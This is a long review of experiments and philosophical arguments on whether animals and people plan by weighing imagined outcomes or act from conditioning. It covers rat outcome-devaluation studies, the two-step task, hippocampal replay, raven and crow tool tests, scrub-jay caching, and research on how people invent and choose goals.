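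Papineau first suggests that no animal can use an action in circumstances where the action has never benefited it or its ancestors. Pavlov's dogs are a counterexample, since a dog that has learned to associate a bell with food will approach when it hears the bell, although approaching a bell has never benefited it before. Papineau therefore sets a stricter requirement, that the animal must use an action to get a result that the action has never before brought to it or its ancestors.

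Rats pass this test too. Anthony Dickinson and G. Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever for dry food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. When the rats later became thirsty, they did not immediately prefer the chain. But if the experimenters let them drink the solution somewhere else while they were thirsty, they pulled the chain when they returned, even though pulling it had never quenched their thirst before.

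Dickinson took this as evidence that the rats combine two pieces of knowledge, that the chain brings sugar solution and that sugar solution quenches thirst, in something like an argument. Papineau agrees that the rats in effect draw an inference, but he thinks they could do it with simpler means. On his account, the rats came to want the solution for itself because during training it always came before relief from hunger. Drinking it while thirsty then linked this want to thirst, so thirst made them want the solution, and wanting it made them pull the chain.

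If this is correct, a new goal can take the place of an inference. The primate could solve its problem in the same way. If hunger has given it a desire to have apples at hand, and a predator arouses the same desire, it will shake the tree without having to imagine the whole sequence or compare it with running away.

Papineau's standard is therefore stricter than Dennett's filter, but it differs in kind from Godfrey-Smith's. Papineau asks whether direct experience could have produced the behaviour, while Godfrey-Smith asks whether the animal assessed the consequences before acting. The rats meet Papineau's standard, but on his own explanation they might do so without assessing the consequences first.

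Papineau then considers learning by watching. Purely as an illustration, he repeats a third-hand story about monkeys in Puerto Rico whose keepers put coconuts in the camp fire until they burst open. The monkeys enjoyed the flesh, but only one of them ever learned to put a coconut in the fire. Japanese quail seem able to learn what an action is good for by seeing another bird benefit from it, so this ability may not be unique to humans. In experiments by Thomas Zentall and his colleagues, quail watched another bird peck at a treadle or step on it, and copied what it did only if they had seen it get food and had been hungry while they watched. Being hungry only later, when they could copy it, was not enough.

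The monkeys suggest a problem for the idea of testing actions in imagination. If a monkey that actually sees a coconut burst in the fire does not go and fetch one, it is unclear why a faint mental picture of the same event should have more effect. Papineau answers that imagination came to guide action through imitation. Watching someone perform an action arouses a tendency to copy it, and watching them get what we want gives us a faint version of their satisfaction, which strengthens the tendency. Picturing the scene would then have the same effect as watching it.

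He presents this as speculation, and the quail results have other possible explanations, such as that hungry quail simply pay more attention to feeding. Still, it is one of the few specific proposals about how a standard that responds to real food or real pain could come to respond to imagined outcomes, which neither Campbell nor Popper explained. It also resembles Dennett's 1975 proposal, since the reward that strengthens the tendency comes from within.

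### How one kind of creature might become the next

The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck objected that it is not obvious how adjustments to existing traits could make human behaviour so different from that of other animals. In his reply, *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), Dennett concedes that he had "skimped" on how Skinnerian creatures could become Popperian, and Popperian creatures Gregorian. He calls his four creatures caricatures of real minds, but still believes they mark innovations that must have evolved somehow, and that any account of intelligence that doesn't beg the question must repeat something like natural selection.

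Part of the difficulty, he says, is that we look at these minds as an engineer would. Neither a Skinnerian nor a Popperian creature understands what it is doing, yet the first seems to us like a lazy person who knows better but tries everything anyway, and the second like a prudent person who decides to build a model first. An engineer also knows in advance what task the design has to perform, whereas evolution finds the ends along with the means.

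This last remark applies to the eight paths, where the animals are thirsty from the start and differ only in how they look for water. No real lineage first acquired a complete set of wants and then better ways to satisfy them. An animal that cannot detect salt at a distance, or remember where it was, would gain little from a strong craving for it, so the craving and the means of satisfying it probably developed together.

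Dennett then sketches some intermediate creatures. In a simple Popperian creature, he suggests, each option immediately arouses a feeling, and these feelings rank the options. An action that the animal is about to perform already has a kind of "smell", attractive or repellent. The rats that Garcia made ill are an extreme case, since one bad experience was enough to turn them against a taste. Dennett says that such a rat has a simple substitute for a fuller model of the world, and that an experimenter can easily trick it.

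People can feel a quick dislike for an idea. Dennett mentions thinkers who shy away from any hypothesis that suggests purpose in nature, without having considered whether it is true. He suspects that creative people learn to tolerate such feelings long enough to find out where an idea leads. The selector in thought would then consist partly of dislikes that we did not choose and may not notice, and practice could change it without our knowing.

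The sketch is plausible as a first step, because it begins with animals that already have feelings about what they encounter and only requires those feelings to come a little earlier. But an animal can have a feeling about an option without judging its consequences. Suppose one of the eight paths attracts an animal because it has often found water there when it was thirsty. When it needs salt, that path may attract it just as much. A planner would choose the path to the salt lick without trying it first, provided it knew what was there and that it needed salt. Dickinson's rats seem not to have known that the solution was what they needed until they drank it while thirsty. Dickinson's test for habits can therefore help to distinguish a planner from a creature guided by such feelings, provided the animal can't learn anything new about the action before it chooses.

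## Experiments that separate planning from conditioning, 1981–2026

### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists call Dickinson's test for habits "outcome devaluation". After a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, the experimenter makes it dislike the pellets. This is done away from the lever, so that it doesn't weaken any connection between the lever and the movement. If the rat then presses less, it must have been pressing to get the pellets.

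The lever must deliver nothing during the test. Otherwise the rat would soon learn that pressing now brings something nasty, and ordinary conditioning would reduce the pressing. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), for example, rats learned which of two levers to press for a given signal, and some then became ill after eating the pellets. These rats pressed as much as the healthy ones when no pellets were available, but they pressed less when the pellets came back.

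Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments with hungry rats that earned one food by pressing a lever and received another food free. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. The researchers then used injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, to give some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the others an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less in a later test without food.

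The free food makes this result convincing because every rat had developed an aversion to one of its foods, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. When the rats could later relearn to press, Adams and Dickinson also found that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Thorndike's law cannot explain this result, because nothing bad had ever followed a press. The rats must have learned which food pressing brought and pressed according to how much they now valued it. In this report's terms, the food was a projected goal.

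The experiment does not show that the rats compared several actions. A rat could expect the pellet, find it repellent and leave the lever alone without considering any other action. It may not even have judged the press by its expected result. Papineau's explanation of Dickinson's thirsty rats would work here too, with a want for the pellets driving the pressing until the illness removed that want.

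### How an action becomes a habit

Adams found in 1982 that devaluation did not reduce pressing in rats that had been trained for much longer. Many psychologists concluded that, with practice, an action gradually comes to depend on habit rather than on the rat's expectations. On this view, first-level selection again controls the action, and the food is no longer a projected goal, even though the rat still appears to be working for it.

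Dickinson argued in 1985 that the amount of training matters less than what the animal experiences during it. A rat new to the task presses the lever a lot at some times and hardly at all at others, and the amount of food it gets varies with its pressing. After long training it presses at a steady rate, so it no longer finds out what happens when it stops. If this is right, a short period of training should also produce a habit, provided that pressing faster or slower makes little difference to the supply of food, and Dickinson reports that it does.

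An experiment that Klossek and colleagues published in 2011 supports him. Each of two actions produced a different video clip as a reward. During training, some participants could choose between the actions while others had only one available at a time, but both groups performed each action equally often. The experimenters then showed one of the clips until the participants tired of it. Those who had been able to choose preferred the action that led to the other clip, while the rest picked both actions equally.

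Habits can also form quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), each trial began when a lever slid into the box. After one session, the 13 rats pressed less for a food they had just eaten their fill of. Within six sessions, eating their fill no longer reduced their pressing. The lever's arrival may have become a strong trigger for pressing.

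An animal acting out of habit may still know what the reward is worth. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) tracked three actions by mice in the same task: pressing a lever, checking the place where the reward arrived, and licking. After long training, the mice kept pressing for a reward that had lost its value, but they checked and licked less, so they must have registered the loss.

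A habitual process and a goal-directed one can both contribute to a single action. Devaluing the food usually reduces pressing without ending it, which is puzzling if the action must be either a habit or goal-directed. Butterfill (2022), in *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science*, says that these labels apply to the processes behind an action, and that both processes can drive the same press. He also mentions a cinema study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more than others did, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it.

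### A reward that should make a planner switch

Devaluation changes an outcome's value once. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, in which values keep changing, so every trial provides some evidence of how a person chooses.

The player first chooses between two Tibetan characters, called A and B here. Character A leads to one screen (call it blue) 70% of the time and another (call it green) 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, and each of the four has its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly during the game, but the 70–30 rule stays the same.

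Suppose the player chooses A, which unusually leads to the green screen, and wins money there. A habit learner should choose A again because it ended in a reward, whereas a planner should switch to B because B usually leads to green, which now looks more promising.

| What happened after the first choice | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual colour, money | Repeats it | Repeats it |
| Unusual colour, money | Repeats it | Switches |
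| Usual colour, no money | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual colour, no money | Switches | Repeats it |

Daw and colleagues call the first way of learning model-free and the second model-based. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it after a reward or the lack of an expected one, without representing where the action leads. A model-based learner keeps a model of what leads to what and uses it to work out an action's value.

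Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that A, B and the best option on each screen all have a value of 0.5, and that the win on green raises the value of whatever the learner gives credit to from 0.5 to 0.6. The model-free learner credits A, so A is now worth 0.6 and B is still worth 0.5. The model-based learner credits the green option and calculates:

- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
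- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

Seventeen people each played 201 trials, and their choices showed signs of both habit learning and planning. They tended to repeat a first choice that had been rewarded, as a habit learner would. But this tendency depended on whether the choice had led to its usual colour, as it would for a planner. Individuals differed a good deal, with a positive effect of reward in 14 of the 17 and the planner's pattern in 10.

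Daw and colleagues then fitted a model in which each player takes a weighted average of the two values, with a fixed weight *w* on the model-based value and 1 − *w* on the model-free one. The median *w* was 0.39. With the numbers above, a player with that weight values A at about 0.57 and B at about 0.53, and so probably chooses A again. But A's lead over B is about 0.045, compared with 0.077 if the win had come on blue, so planning can influence a person's choices without reversing most of them.

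The players did the task in a brain scanner. Many neuroscientists had linked the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, with model-free learning, because activity there follows the difference between expected and received rewards. Daw and colleagues found that the expectations behind this signal were partly model-based, and more so in people whose choices relied more on planning. This counts against the view that conditioning and planning use separate brain systems that compete only over the final choice.

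The 61% weight for model-free values may reflect the task as much as the people playing it. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) found in simulations that planning did not make choices on this task more accurate, so players would lose nothing by rarely planning. Some choices that look model-free could also come from people repeating both steps as a single unit, a possibility raised in the title of *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* Players also need to know the 70–30 rule before they can use it. In a 2026 version of the task, described in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, participants knew that each spaceship usually led to one planet and sometimes to the other, and they had 25 practice trials before 500 real ones.

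The choices in this task depend on predicted outcomes. The model that Daw and colleagues fitted calculates a value for both candidates, but a person could think "green is paying, and B usually leads to green" and choose B without considering A. A variant in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) suits this strategy because only one of the four final options has a high chance of paying at any time. The player can start with that option and work back to the first choice that most often leads to it. This is still planning, since an expected result guides the choice, but it is hardly trial and error in imagination.

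### Brain activity that runs ahead of the rat

Brain recordings might reveal options that an agent considered and rejected, which its choices alone can't. The best-known recordings come from the hippocampus, a region that rats and people need for memory of places and events. Some of its neurons, called place cells, each fire when the animal is in a particular spot, so researchers can estimate the animal's location from their activity. When a rat is standing still in a maze and the cells for a place further along fire, they represent that place rather than the rat's current location.

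In 2007, Adam Johnson and A. David Redish looked for such activity in rats that paused where a maze divided, the behaviour that Muenzinger had called vicarious trial and error. They found that the position represented in the rat's brain sometimes ran ahead of the rat along one arm and then the other. Tolman could only watch the rat's head turn, but this finding was evidence that its brain was following each path while its body stayed still.

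This comes closer to showing candidates than the lever experiments do. But a planner also has to rate the candidates, and the brain could represent one path and then the other without rating them. The sequence might just reflect the rat's attention moving between the arms, or a memory of earlier runs.

Place cells seem to represent the route, not what makes it worth taking. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* (2016) studied six rats in a maze with four routes, two of which led to the same goal. Before the routes separated, the activity of groups of cells already differed according to which route the rat was about to take. It differed even between the two routes to the shared goal, so it did not depend on the goal. If the hippocampus supplies candidates, some other part of the brain must supply the standard for judging them, or at least apply it.

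Other recordings show that activity before a choice predicts what the animal will do. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2021) found that activity in both regions predicted a rat's coming turn while it was still on the stem shared by the left and right routes. In *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* (2022), rats had to find food in one of three sand-filled wells. Cells that were active in the start box mostly belonged to the path the rat would take outwards, and on one trial, activity for the right well and the way to it appeared seconds before the rat left. Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*, found that hippocampal activity also differs between overlapping routes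 in mice that choose when to set off in search of water. But we would expect activity to predict the chosen route even if the animal had thought of no other. Evidence of selection would also have to include activity for the routes it rejected.

Losing options are easier to find in replay, in which place cells run through a path in tens or hundreds of milliseconds, much faster than the animal could cover it. But replay happens mostly during sleep or quiet rest, when the animal often has no choice to make. Researchers first connected it with the storage of memories. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* (Pfeiffer, 2018) adds two possibilities, that replay may retrieve memories to guide later behaviour and that it may merely reflect how the cells already connect with one another. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) reports support for a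 role in both memory and decisions, along with apparent inconsistencies in the data.

*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) is one of the studies that favour memory over planning as the function of replay. Four rats learned that one arm of a maze gave a shock and another was safe. If replay helped them plan, it should have been common just before they chose an arm, but nearly all of it happened at the main reward site, where each rat waited ten seconds between trials.

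In one of the few exceptions, a rat replayed the shock arm twice just before a choice and then entered the safe arm, as expected if it was making a vicarious trial of the bad path and rejecting it. Another rat twice replayed the shock arm and then the safe arm, which could have been deliberation if the experimenters had allowed it a choice on those trials. With so few events, either pattern could be a coincidence. The overall result also has little bearing on Johnson and Redish's sequences, which occurred while the rats were awake and hesitating, so it weakens the case for planning by replay more than the case for look-ahead at the choice point.

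The evidence that one brain does both jobs is better in people. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that before a choice, people's rapid replay of the paths they might take increased when planning was more beneficial. After they learned the result, replay favoured paths they had rarely visited recently, as if to keep those memories from fading. The replay before the choice covered several possible paths and increased when it would be useful, as second-level selection predicts. But the brain may replay the paths in preparation for a choice that it makes by other means. To rule this out, researchers would have to interrupt the replay of one path and see whether the choice changes as it should when that candidate is lost.

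### Ravens that pick the right tool for later

Some researchers have looked for planning in animals by giving them a chance to prepare for an event hours away. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath did this with ravens. Lind (2018) describes their design in detail in *What can associative learning do for planning?* and disputes their conclusion.

The ravens first learned to put a stone into an apparatus to get food, and to exchange a bottle cap for food with a human. They also handled several other objects that never earned them food. Then, while the apparatus or the human was unavailable, each raven chose one object from a set containing the useful one and three useless ones. It could use the object 15 minutes later, or 17 hours later in another version. In some tests the set also included a small piece of food that the raven could eat at once.

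The ravens picked the useful object well above chance, and usually preferred it to the small reward. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens can plan flexibly for the future, as great apes seem to. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call had reported similar results with orangutans and bonobos in 2006. The apes chose a tube or a hook, left the room, and used it when they came back an hour later or the next day.

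Lind thinks the animals may have learned to value the tools. A click that has often come before food becomes rewarding to a rabbit, which will then work just to hear it. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. In the same way, the apparatus could become valuable to a raven because food follows it, and the stone because the apparatus follows the stone.

His model stores two kinds of value. One, *v*, is the value of performing an action towards an object. The other, *w*, is the value of being in a situation. When an animal acts and finds itself in a new situation, both move part of the way towards *u* + *w*, where *u* is the inborn value of the new situation and *w* is what it has come to be worth through learning:

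- Δ*v* = α(*u* + *w*_new − *v*)
- Δ*w*_old = α(*u* + *w*_new − *w*_old)

Lind sets α to 0.2, starts every *v* at 1 and gives the good food a *u* of 6. If we ignore a small penalty for acting, the first success raises the value of the apparatus from 0 to 1.2. The value of taking the stone falls to 0.8 on that run, because the apparatus was still worth 0 when the raven reached it. On the second run the raven reaches an apparatus worth 1.2, so the value of taking the stone begins to rise, and after eight successful runs it is about 3.1. Five unrewarded encounters with a useless object cut the value of taking that object to about 0.33.

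The model picks each option with probability proportional to e^*v*, so options with higher values are more likely to be chosen. With one stone and three useless objects, the chance of taking the stone is e^3.1 / (e^3.1 + 3e^0.33), or roughly 85%, compared with 25% for a random choice. The delay hardly matters, because the values don't fade. The model chooses the stone without representing the food, the apparatus or the next morning.

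Lind simulated 500 animals going through each study. They chose the useful objects more often than the useless ones, and the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as the real ravens had. The ravens had more practice and had learned that the other objects were useless. Without conditioned reinforcement, the model failed, and the simulated ravens increasingly took the small piece of food.

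The simulation's fit wasn't perfect. Real ravens did better with the stone than simulated ones, which Lind attributes to their long experience with people and objects. The largest mismatch was in a test that Mulcahy and Call had added to rule out conditioning. A new group of apes found a reward on their return if they had brought the right tool, but they did not have to use it. They brought it on only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the simulation predicted. Lind points out that a larger penalty for acting would reduce the gap. Adjusting the model after the fact does little to defend it, though 16 trials with a few apes are also weak evidence against it.

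Lind claims only that we cannot rule out conditioning as the whole explanation, and this seems right. He does not show that ravens learn this way, and he did not test whether a planning model would fit as well or better. Osvath and Kabadayi could also reply that their ravens meet the definition of flexible planning they proposed, which requires decisions about a future the animal cannot currently perceive, in an area for which it has no inborn predisposition. Lind agrees that such behaviour can meet this definition. But his model also meets it, and he says the model cannot mentally simulate different outcomes, so meeting the definition does not show whether ravens can.

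The raven test has the opposite weakness to the lever test. The raven has four or five candidate objects to choose from, but nothing shows that it compares them by their expected results. To test this by devaluation, an experimenter could teach ravens that the stone brings one food and the bottle cap another, let them eat their fill of one food, and then offer both objects without rewarding either choice. Lind recommends testing without reward because the animals in both studies kept earning food for correct choices and so could keep learning throughout.

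### Crows, children and a falling block

Another way to separate planning from conditioning is to require an action that has never been rewarded. In *Of babies and birds*, Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014) built a clear plastic box and placed a reward on a small platform inside it. If a block fell onto the platform, the platform turned and dropped the reward out of the box.

Five wild-caught New Caledonian crows first made the block fall by accident. It lay on a ledge inside the box with meat attached, and when a crow pulled at the meat, the block fell, the platform turned and a second piece of meat came out. On other trials the block lay on the ground outside, and the crow had to pick it up and drop it through a hole above the platform to get the meat. The crow had never been rewarded for picking up the block, but it had seen meat come out when the block fell.

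Every crow saw the block work 100 times and had 100 chances to use it from the ground, but none ever did. They soon learned to push the block off the ledge even before pulling at the meat, as Thorndike's law would predict. At first they also touched the block on the ground, and three of them picked it up and dropped it, but by the end they ignored it. Crows are physically able to perform the whole action, because three others learned it when the experimenters rewarded each step towards it, though it took them about 112 trials on average.

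Twenty-two children, all within two weeks of their second birthday, had the same task with a marble instead of meat. Sixteen put the block through the right hole. One of them did so before seeing the block work, so Taylor and colleagues excluded that child from further analysis. The other fifteen needed about six trials, roughly half of which were accidental demonstrations.

Putting the block through any of the box's five other holes would do nothing. Of the fourteen successful children whose behaviour the researchers could analyse closely, nine used only the right hole, which would be very unlikely if they were choosing holes at random. The other five tried a wrong hole first and may have found the solution by ordinary trial and error.

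The comparison between the species is less secure than the children's performance. Two-year-olds are used to puzzle boxes and to people saying "it's your turn to get the ball," but wild crows are not. A reply, *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, calls the conclusion about crows premature on methodological and theoretical grounds. In an earlier experiment, New Caledonian crows pushed down a platform with their beaks to get food, and later dropped a stone on it when it was out of reach.

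Taylor and colleagues think the difference is that those crows had felt the platform move under their beaks, whereas their own crows had only watched one object move another. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* (2016) also lists explanations that require less understanding. For example, a crow might pick up a stone to extend its reach, find it too short, and drop it, which happens to work. Taylor (2020) reviews later research and still finds growing evidence that these crows do not reason about hidden causal mechanisms. But a species can lack that ability and still predict the results of actions it knows well, so the five crows' failure does not show that crows cannot plan.

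Conditioning is a poor explanation for the nine children who went straight to the right hole, since nobody had rewarded them for lifting the block. They must have used something they had learned by watching. They may have predicted that the block would fall and turn the platform, or simply tried to make the same event happen again. As with Köhler's apes, nothing in their behaviour shows that they imagined the other five holes and rejected them. The five children who put the block in a wrong hole did try several holes, but by hand rather than in thought.

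The children adopted a new instrumental goal, getting the block onto the platform, because they wanted the marble. They had begun to want marbles during the experiment, when the experimenter gave each child one to roll down a toy run so that the child would want more.

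## Experiments on how an outcome becomes a goal, 1991–2026

### Tasting food in a new state

Rats often need contact with an outcome before their actions reflect its current value to them, like the children who wanted marbles after playing with one. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson called this "incentive learning" and began publishing experiments on it in 1991.

In one experiment, thirsty rats pressed a lever for a sweet drink in a single session, and an injection of lithium chloride then made some of them ill. Those rats later pressed less than the healthy rats, but only if they had tasted the drink again before the test. Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiments had not shown that this second taste was needed, because they paired the food with illness several times, so the rats ate it again after their first illness and could discover that they now disliked it.

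Hunger works in much the same way. *On the origin of the reward function* describes a study in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then fed one group until it was full and kept the other hungry. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports what happens after such changes, in both directions:

| State in training | State in test | Has the rat eaten this food in the new state? | Pressing at first |
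|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Full | No | Unchanged |
| Hungry | Full | Yes | Falls |
| Full | Hungry | No | Unchanged |
| Full | Hungry | Yes | Rises |

Perhaps any return to the training box would excite a hungry animal, even without sucrose. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports a version of the experiment with mice that can separate the effect of the box from that of the sucrose. Some mice had sucrose again in the training context, some had it in their home cage, some went back to the context without sucrose, and some had neither. The groups were small, with 5 to 11 mice each.

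When a hungry rat decides whether to press the lever, it seems to rely on a value it learned by eating the food while hungry. Hunger alone does not automatically make it rate the food more highly. This helps explain how a standard for real food can also apply to imagined food. Natural selection makes food taste good to a hungry animal, and after the animal has eaten a food and found it good, the thought of that food carries some of the value. The animal has to learn this separately for hunger and for thirst, as Dickinson's thirsty rats did with the sugar solution.

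The need for salt can draw an animal towards a cue it associates with salt, without the animal calculating what an action would bring. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had tasted salt mixed with something bitter or sour. When they later lacked sodium for the first time, they sought out and drank the bitter or sour liquid because they associated its taste with salt. The liquid no longer contained salt, and the rats had never tasted salt while lacking sodium.

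People can give an outcome value at once, with no such contact. In the experiments of *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), people treated new abstract images as goals, and reaching those images then reinforced their choices. But they learned less well this way. The paper attributes this to working memory, because people have to hold the goal in mind to recognise success. They learned less accurately as the number of possible goals increased, and the disadvantage was much smaller when the goal images stayed the same throughout, which suggests that a familiar goal takes less effort to use.

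In these experiments, of course, the participants already wanted to do what the experimenter asked. The images were instrumental goals.

### Planning for a want that has not arrived

A rat that must taste a drink while thirsty to learn its value seems poorly equipped to prepare for future thirst. Gulz (1991), in *The Planning of Action as a Cognitive and Biological Phenomenon*, calls planning "immediate" when it serves only a want the agent has now, and "anticipatory" when it also serves a want the agent expects to have later. In her opening example, two friends are on the last evening of a holiday. Irene feels hungry and lively, so she takes a bus to a seafood restaurant. Anita isn't tired either, but she stays behind because she expects to be tired on the ferry the next day.

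Storing food for the winter is not enough to show anticipatory planning. Squirrels do it by instinct and, according to Gulz, ignore changes that affect what they will need, such as a steady supply of food. She proposed testing whether an animal changes its preparations when it has reason to expect different needs. She found no convincing evidence of anticipatory planning in any species but ours, though she thought chimpanzees and several other mammals could plan for present wants.

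This is close to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that animals other than humans cannot anticipate needs they do not currently have. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis named it in 1997 after the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, whom Gulz thanks for their influence on her. The raven experiments barely test this hypothesis, because a raven that chooses a stone at night and uses it in the morning may want food both times.

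In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues, Dickinson among them, tested the hypothesis with western scrub-jays, which hide food and recover it later. Each jay spent alternate mornings in two rooms, one that always had breakfast and one that never did. In the evenings the jays ate powdered pine nuts, which they could not hide. One evening the experimenters unexpectedly gave them whole nuts, and the jays hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast as in the other. In a second experiment, one room had peanuts for breakfast and the other had dog kibble, and the jays tended to hide each food in the room that lacked it.

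The jays had never been able to hide food in these rooms before, so past rewards for doing so cannot explain their choice. But they may have inherited a tendency to store food wherever they had found it scarce. They may also have been hungry in the evening, in which case they were preparing for a hunger they already felt.

In another experiment published that year, Sérgio Correia, Dickinson and Nicola Clayton let jays eat one food until they were tired of it, then offered them that food and another to hide. Before the jays recovered their stores, the experimenters fed some of them the other food, so that they would then prefer the first. On the first round these jays mostly hid the food they wanted at the time, but on later rounds they shifted towards the food they would want at recovery.

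This is better evidence against the hypothesis, but the shift came only after the jays had been through the whole sequence once, so recovering a food they liked could have rewarded them for hiding it. Suddendorf and Corballis replied in 2008 that neither study required foresight, and that hiding food is a specialised activity, so we cannot infer a general ability to plan from it.

Later research has weakened the case that jays plan for the future. Piero Amodio and colleagues (2021) designed a test in which planning and a habit of making up for past shortages would lead Eurasian jays to hide food in different places. In two experiments the jays showed neither pattern and spread their food about evenly. Johanni Brea, Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner (2023) built a model that learns by association and reward and cannot simulate future events. It reproduced the results of 28 experiments with food-hiding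 birds. The scrub-jay experiments no longer look like a clear refutation of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, though the later findings don't prove that jays lack foresight.

Humans are not especially good at choosing for a future appetite either. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. People who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick something unhealthy, although that hunger would be gone by then. Their current hunger affected how they rated the snack, even though they could represent how hungry they would be the following week.

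### Inventing a game

Gareth Wild set himself the goal of parking in every space in a supermarket car park. Neither hunger nor any reward for parking in the last space explains this. *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) cites him as an example of how odd human goals can be, then describes an experiment on goals that people make up.

Participants explored a virtual child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects. They had to invent a single-player game with a way of keeping score, and could try it and revise it. They produced 98 usable games. In one, the player had to throw a ball so that it bounced back off the wall.

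Davidson and colleagues translated each game by hand into a small computer program that takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. For the wall game, it would check that the player threw the ball, the ball then touched the wall, and the player then caught it. On this view, a goal is a standard that someone can build from familiar parts and apply to any course of action, including one nobody has tried.

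The five most common structures accounted for 47.5% of all those in the games, while half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. People also seemed to consider what would work. They often asked players to stack blocks, but never balls. So their knowledge of how objects behave limited which goals they proposed, just as a planner's knowledge limits which actions it considers.

A second program then generated new games by a process that fits the scheme of variation, selector and retention. The candidates were goals instead of actions:

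1. It scored a game on 89 features, such as how complex it was and how well its parts fitted together. It had learned how much weight to give each feature by comparing human games with randomly damaged versions of them.
2. It took a stored game and changed it at random, sometimes by combining it with parts of another.
3. It kept the new game if that game was the first of its general type, or scored higher than the stored game of the same type.

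In the preprint by Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), a hundred other people rated a selection of the games without knowing where they came from. They scored generated games about the same as human games of the same type on all seven questions. Generated games of new types did worse, scoring about 1.4 points lower than human games for human-likeness and about one point lower for fun on a five-point scale. Some of them combined parts that made little sense together, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks.

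Davidson and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call the first set of generated games indistinguishable from human ones, because raters often disagreed with one another, which makes small differences hard to detect. A more important limitation for the origin of goals is that the program selects games for their resemblance to games people have already made. It could produce a plausible goal without any equivalent of the interest that makes a person want to play. The results also don't show that participants thought of several games and rejected most of them.

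### Goals of no evident use

*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) proposes that people take up such goals because even a foolish or unachievable goal contains information that helps them think. The goal determines what would count as a solution, so a person can judge ideas against it and may discover something that neither prior knowledge nor observation would have supplied. Those ideas can spread to people who never shared the goal. A child who decides to build a truck that carries trucks has to work out how wide to make it and how to stop the load rolling off, and she may later use the same ideas to pack a suitcase.

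Experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz suggest that taking on pointless difficulty is a regular part of play. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, four- and five-year-olds acted efficiently when they simply had to fetch or find something, but took on unnecessary difficulty to get the same kind of thing when they were playing. In an earlier paper, *Exploratory play, rational action, and efficient search*, Chu and Schulz propose that setting up problems with needless difficulty is a defining feature of human play.

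A child may care only about the truck, not about practising thinking, just as a hungry animal may care only about eating. If Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz are right, the benefit to thinking could explain why natural selection or culture favoured people who readily take up arbitrary goals, but not why this child chose trucks. They also say little about the drawbacks, though some people spend years on a goal that teaches them nothing.

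Once people have chosen a goal, they tend to keep it. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that this attachment often looks irrational but is useful because it saves the effort of reconsidering, protects the goal from distraction, and keeps people motivated when no reward is in sight. The cathedral builder may have begun for wages or out of piety, and kept going partly because people don't reconsider every decision each day.

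### Choosing by progress

People also choose among goals already available to them. They could choose by learning progress, the rate at which they are getting better at something. A person who did this would avoid tasks she has mastered and tasks she cannot learn, because she improves at neither. According to *The Curious U*, researchers first proposed this rule for artificial agents, and others later suggested that the human brain uses something like it.

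Two experiments support the suggestion. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), people moved freely among learning activities of different difficulty, and both success and recent improvement influenced what they chose. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues), people stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more from it. When they moved, they favoured environments where they expected to learn and ones that looked new.

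Someone trying to open a combination lock sees no improvement until it opens, but she still makes progress because each wrong combination leaves fewer to try. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues call this latent learning progress in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*. To notice this progress, a person needs an internal model of the problem.

They tested the idea on 175 undergraduates in a game about alchemy. On each of 144 trials, the player chose one of six potions to make and then guessed its recipe. Potions needed either two or four ingredients in the right order, which allowed 12 or 24 possible recipes. Players received no payment for success. On average, they chose each four-ingredient potion more often than each two-ingredient one, although they succeeded at it less often.

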